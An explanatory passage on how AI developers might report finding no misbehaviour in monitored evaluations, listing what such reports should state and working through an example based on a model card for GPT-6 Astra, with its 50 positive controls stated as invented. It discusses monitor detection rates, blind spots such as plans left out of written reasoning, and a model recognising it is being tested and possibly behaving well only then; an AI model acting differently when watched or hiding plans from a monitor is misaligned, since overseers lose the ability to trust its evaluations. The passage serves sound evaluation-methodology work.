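Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a rule for testing whether a model's explanation of an answer uses the same internal process that produced the answer. Under this rule, a negative result supports only the conclusion "not established", and only for the intervention, location, measurement and strength tested. The same limits suit reports that no misbehaviour was found, although a report with a known detection rate can also give an upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour.

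Such a report should state:

- **The inputs and any alterations.** This includes who or what chose them, how many gave the model a real opportunity to misbehave, and whether anyone shortened, translated, summarised or simulated any part. It should also give the share of runs in which the model showed signs of recognising a test.
- **The threshold.** Readers need to know what counts as a flag, what text the developer used to set the threshold, and whether anyone changed it after seeing the results.
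- **The detection rate under matching conditions.** If the only available rate comes from another model or another kind of misbehaviour, the report should make that clear.
- **The positive controls.** The report should give the number of known cases, the number caught, and how the testers produced them.
- **The largest misbehaviour rate still compatible with the result.** This bound should come with the assumptions behind it, such as independent misses.

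For example, OpenAI says of severity-4 conduct that "we have not observed GPT-6 Astra taking actions that fall into this category". A fuller version might read as follows, with the 50 controls and their results invented and the other figures taken from the card.

> Our monitor gave no severity-4 rating in 54,218 simulated coding tasks drawn from our employees' past work. Astra wrote only the final turn of each task, and another model simulated the tools. We put 50 known severity-4 cases through the same simulator and monitor, at the same threshold, and the monitor caught 40, so its detection rate for such cases is probably at least 68%. We had instructed the models to misbehave in all 50 cases. If unprompted cases are equally easy to detect and the monitor's misses are independent, our result is compatible with up to 1 case in about 12,000 tasks. Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of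 tasks. If it always behaves well when it mentions one, the limit rises to 1 in about 11,000. We have not established a limit for longer tasks or for plans that Astra leaves out of its written reasoning.

The detection rate and the misbehaviour rate each have a 5% chance of lying outside their bounds, so the limit of 1 in 12,000 holds with at least 90% confidence if the assumptions are right. Without positive controls, the developer could report the number of tasks and that none were flagged, but could not give a limit.
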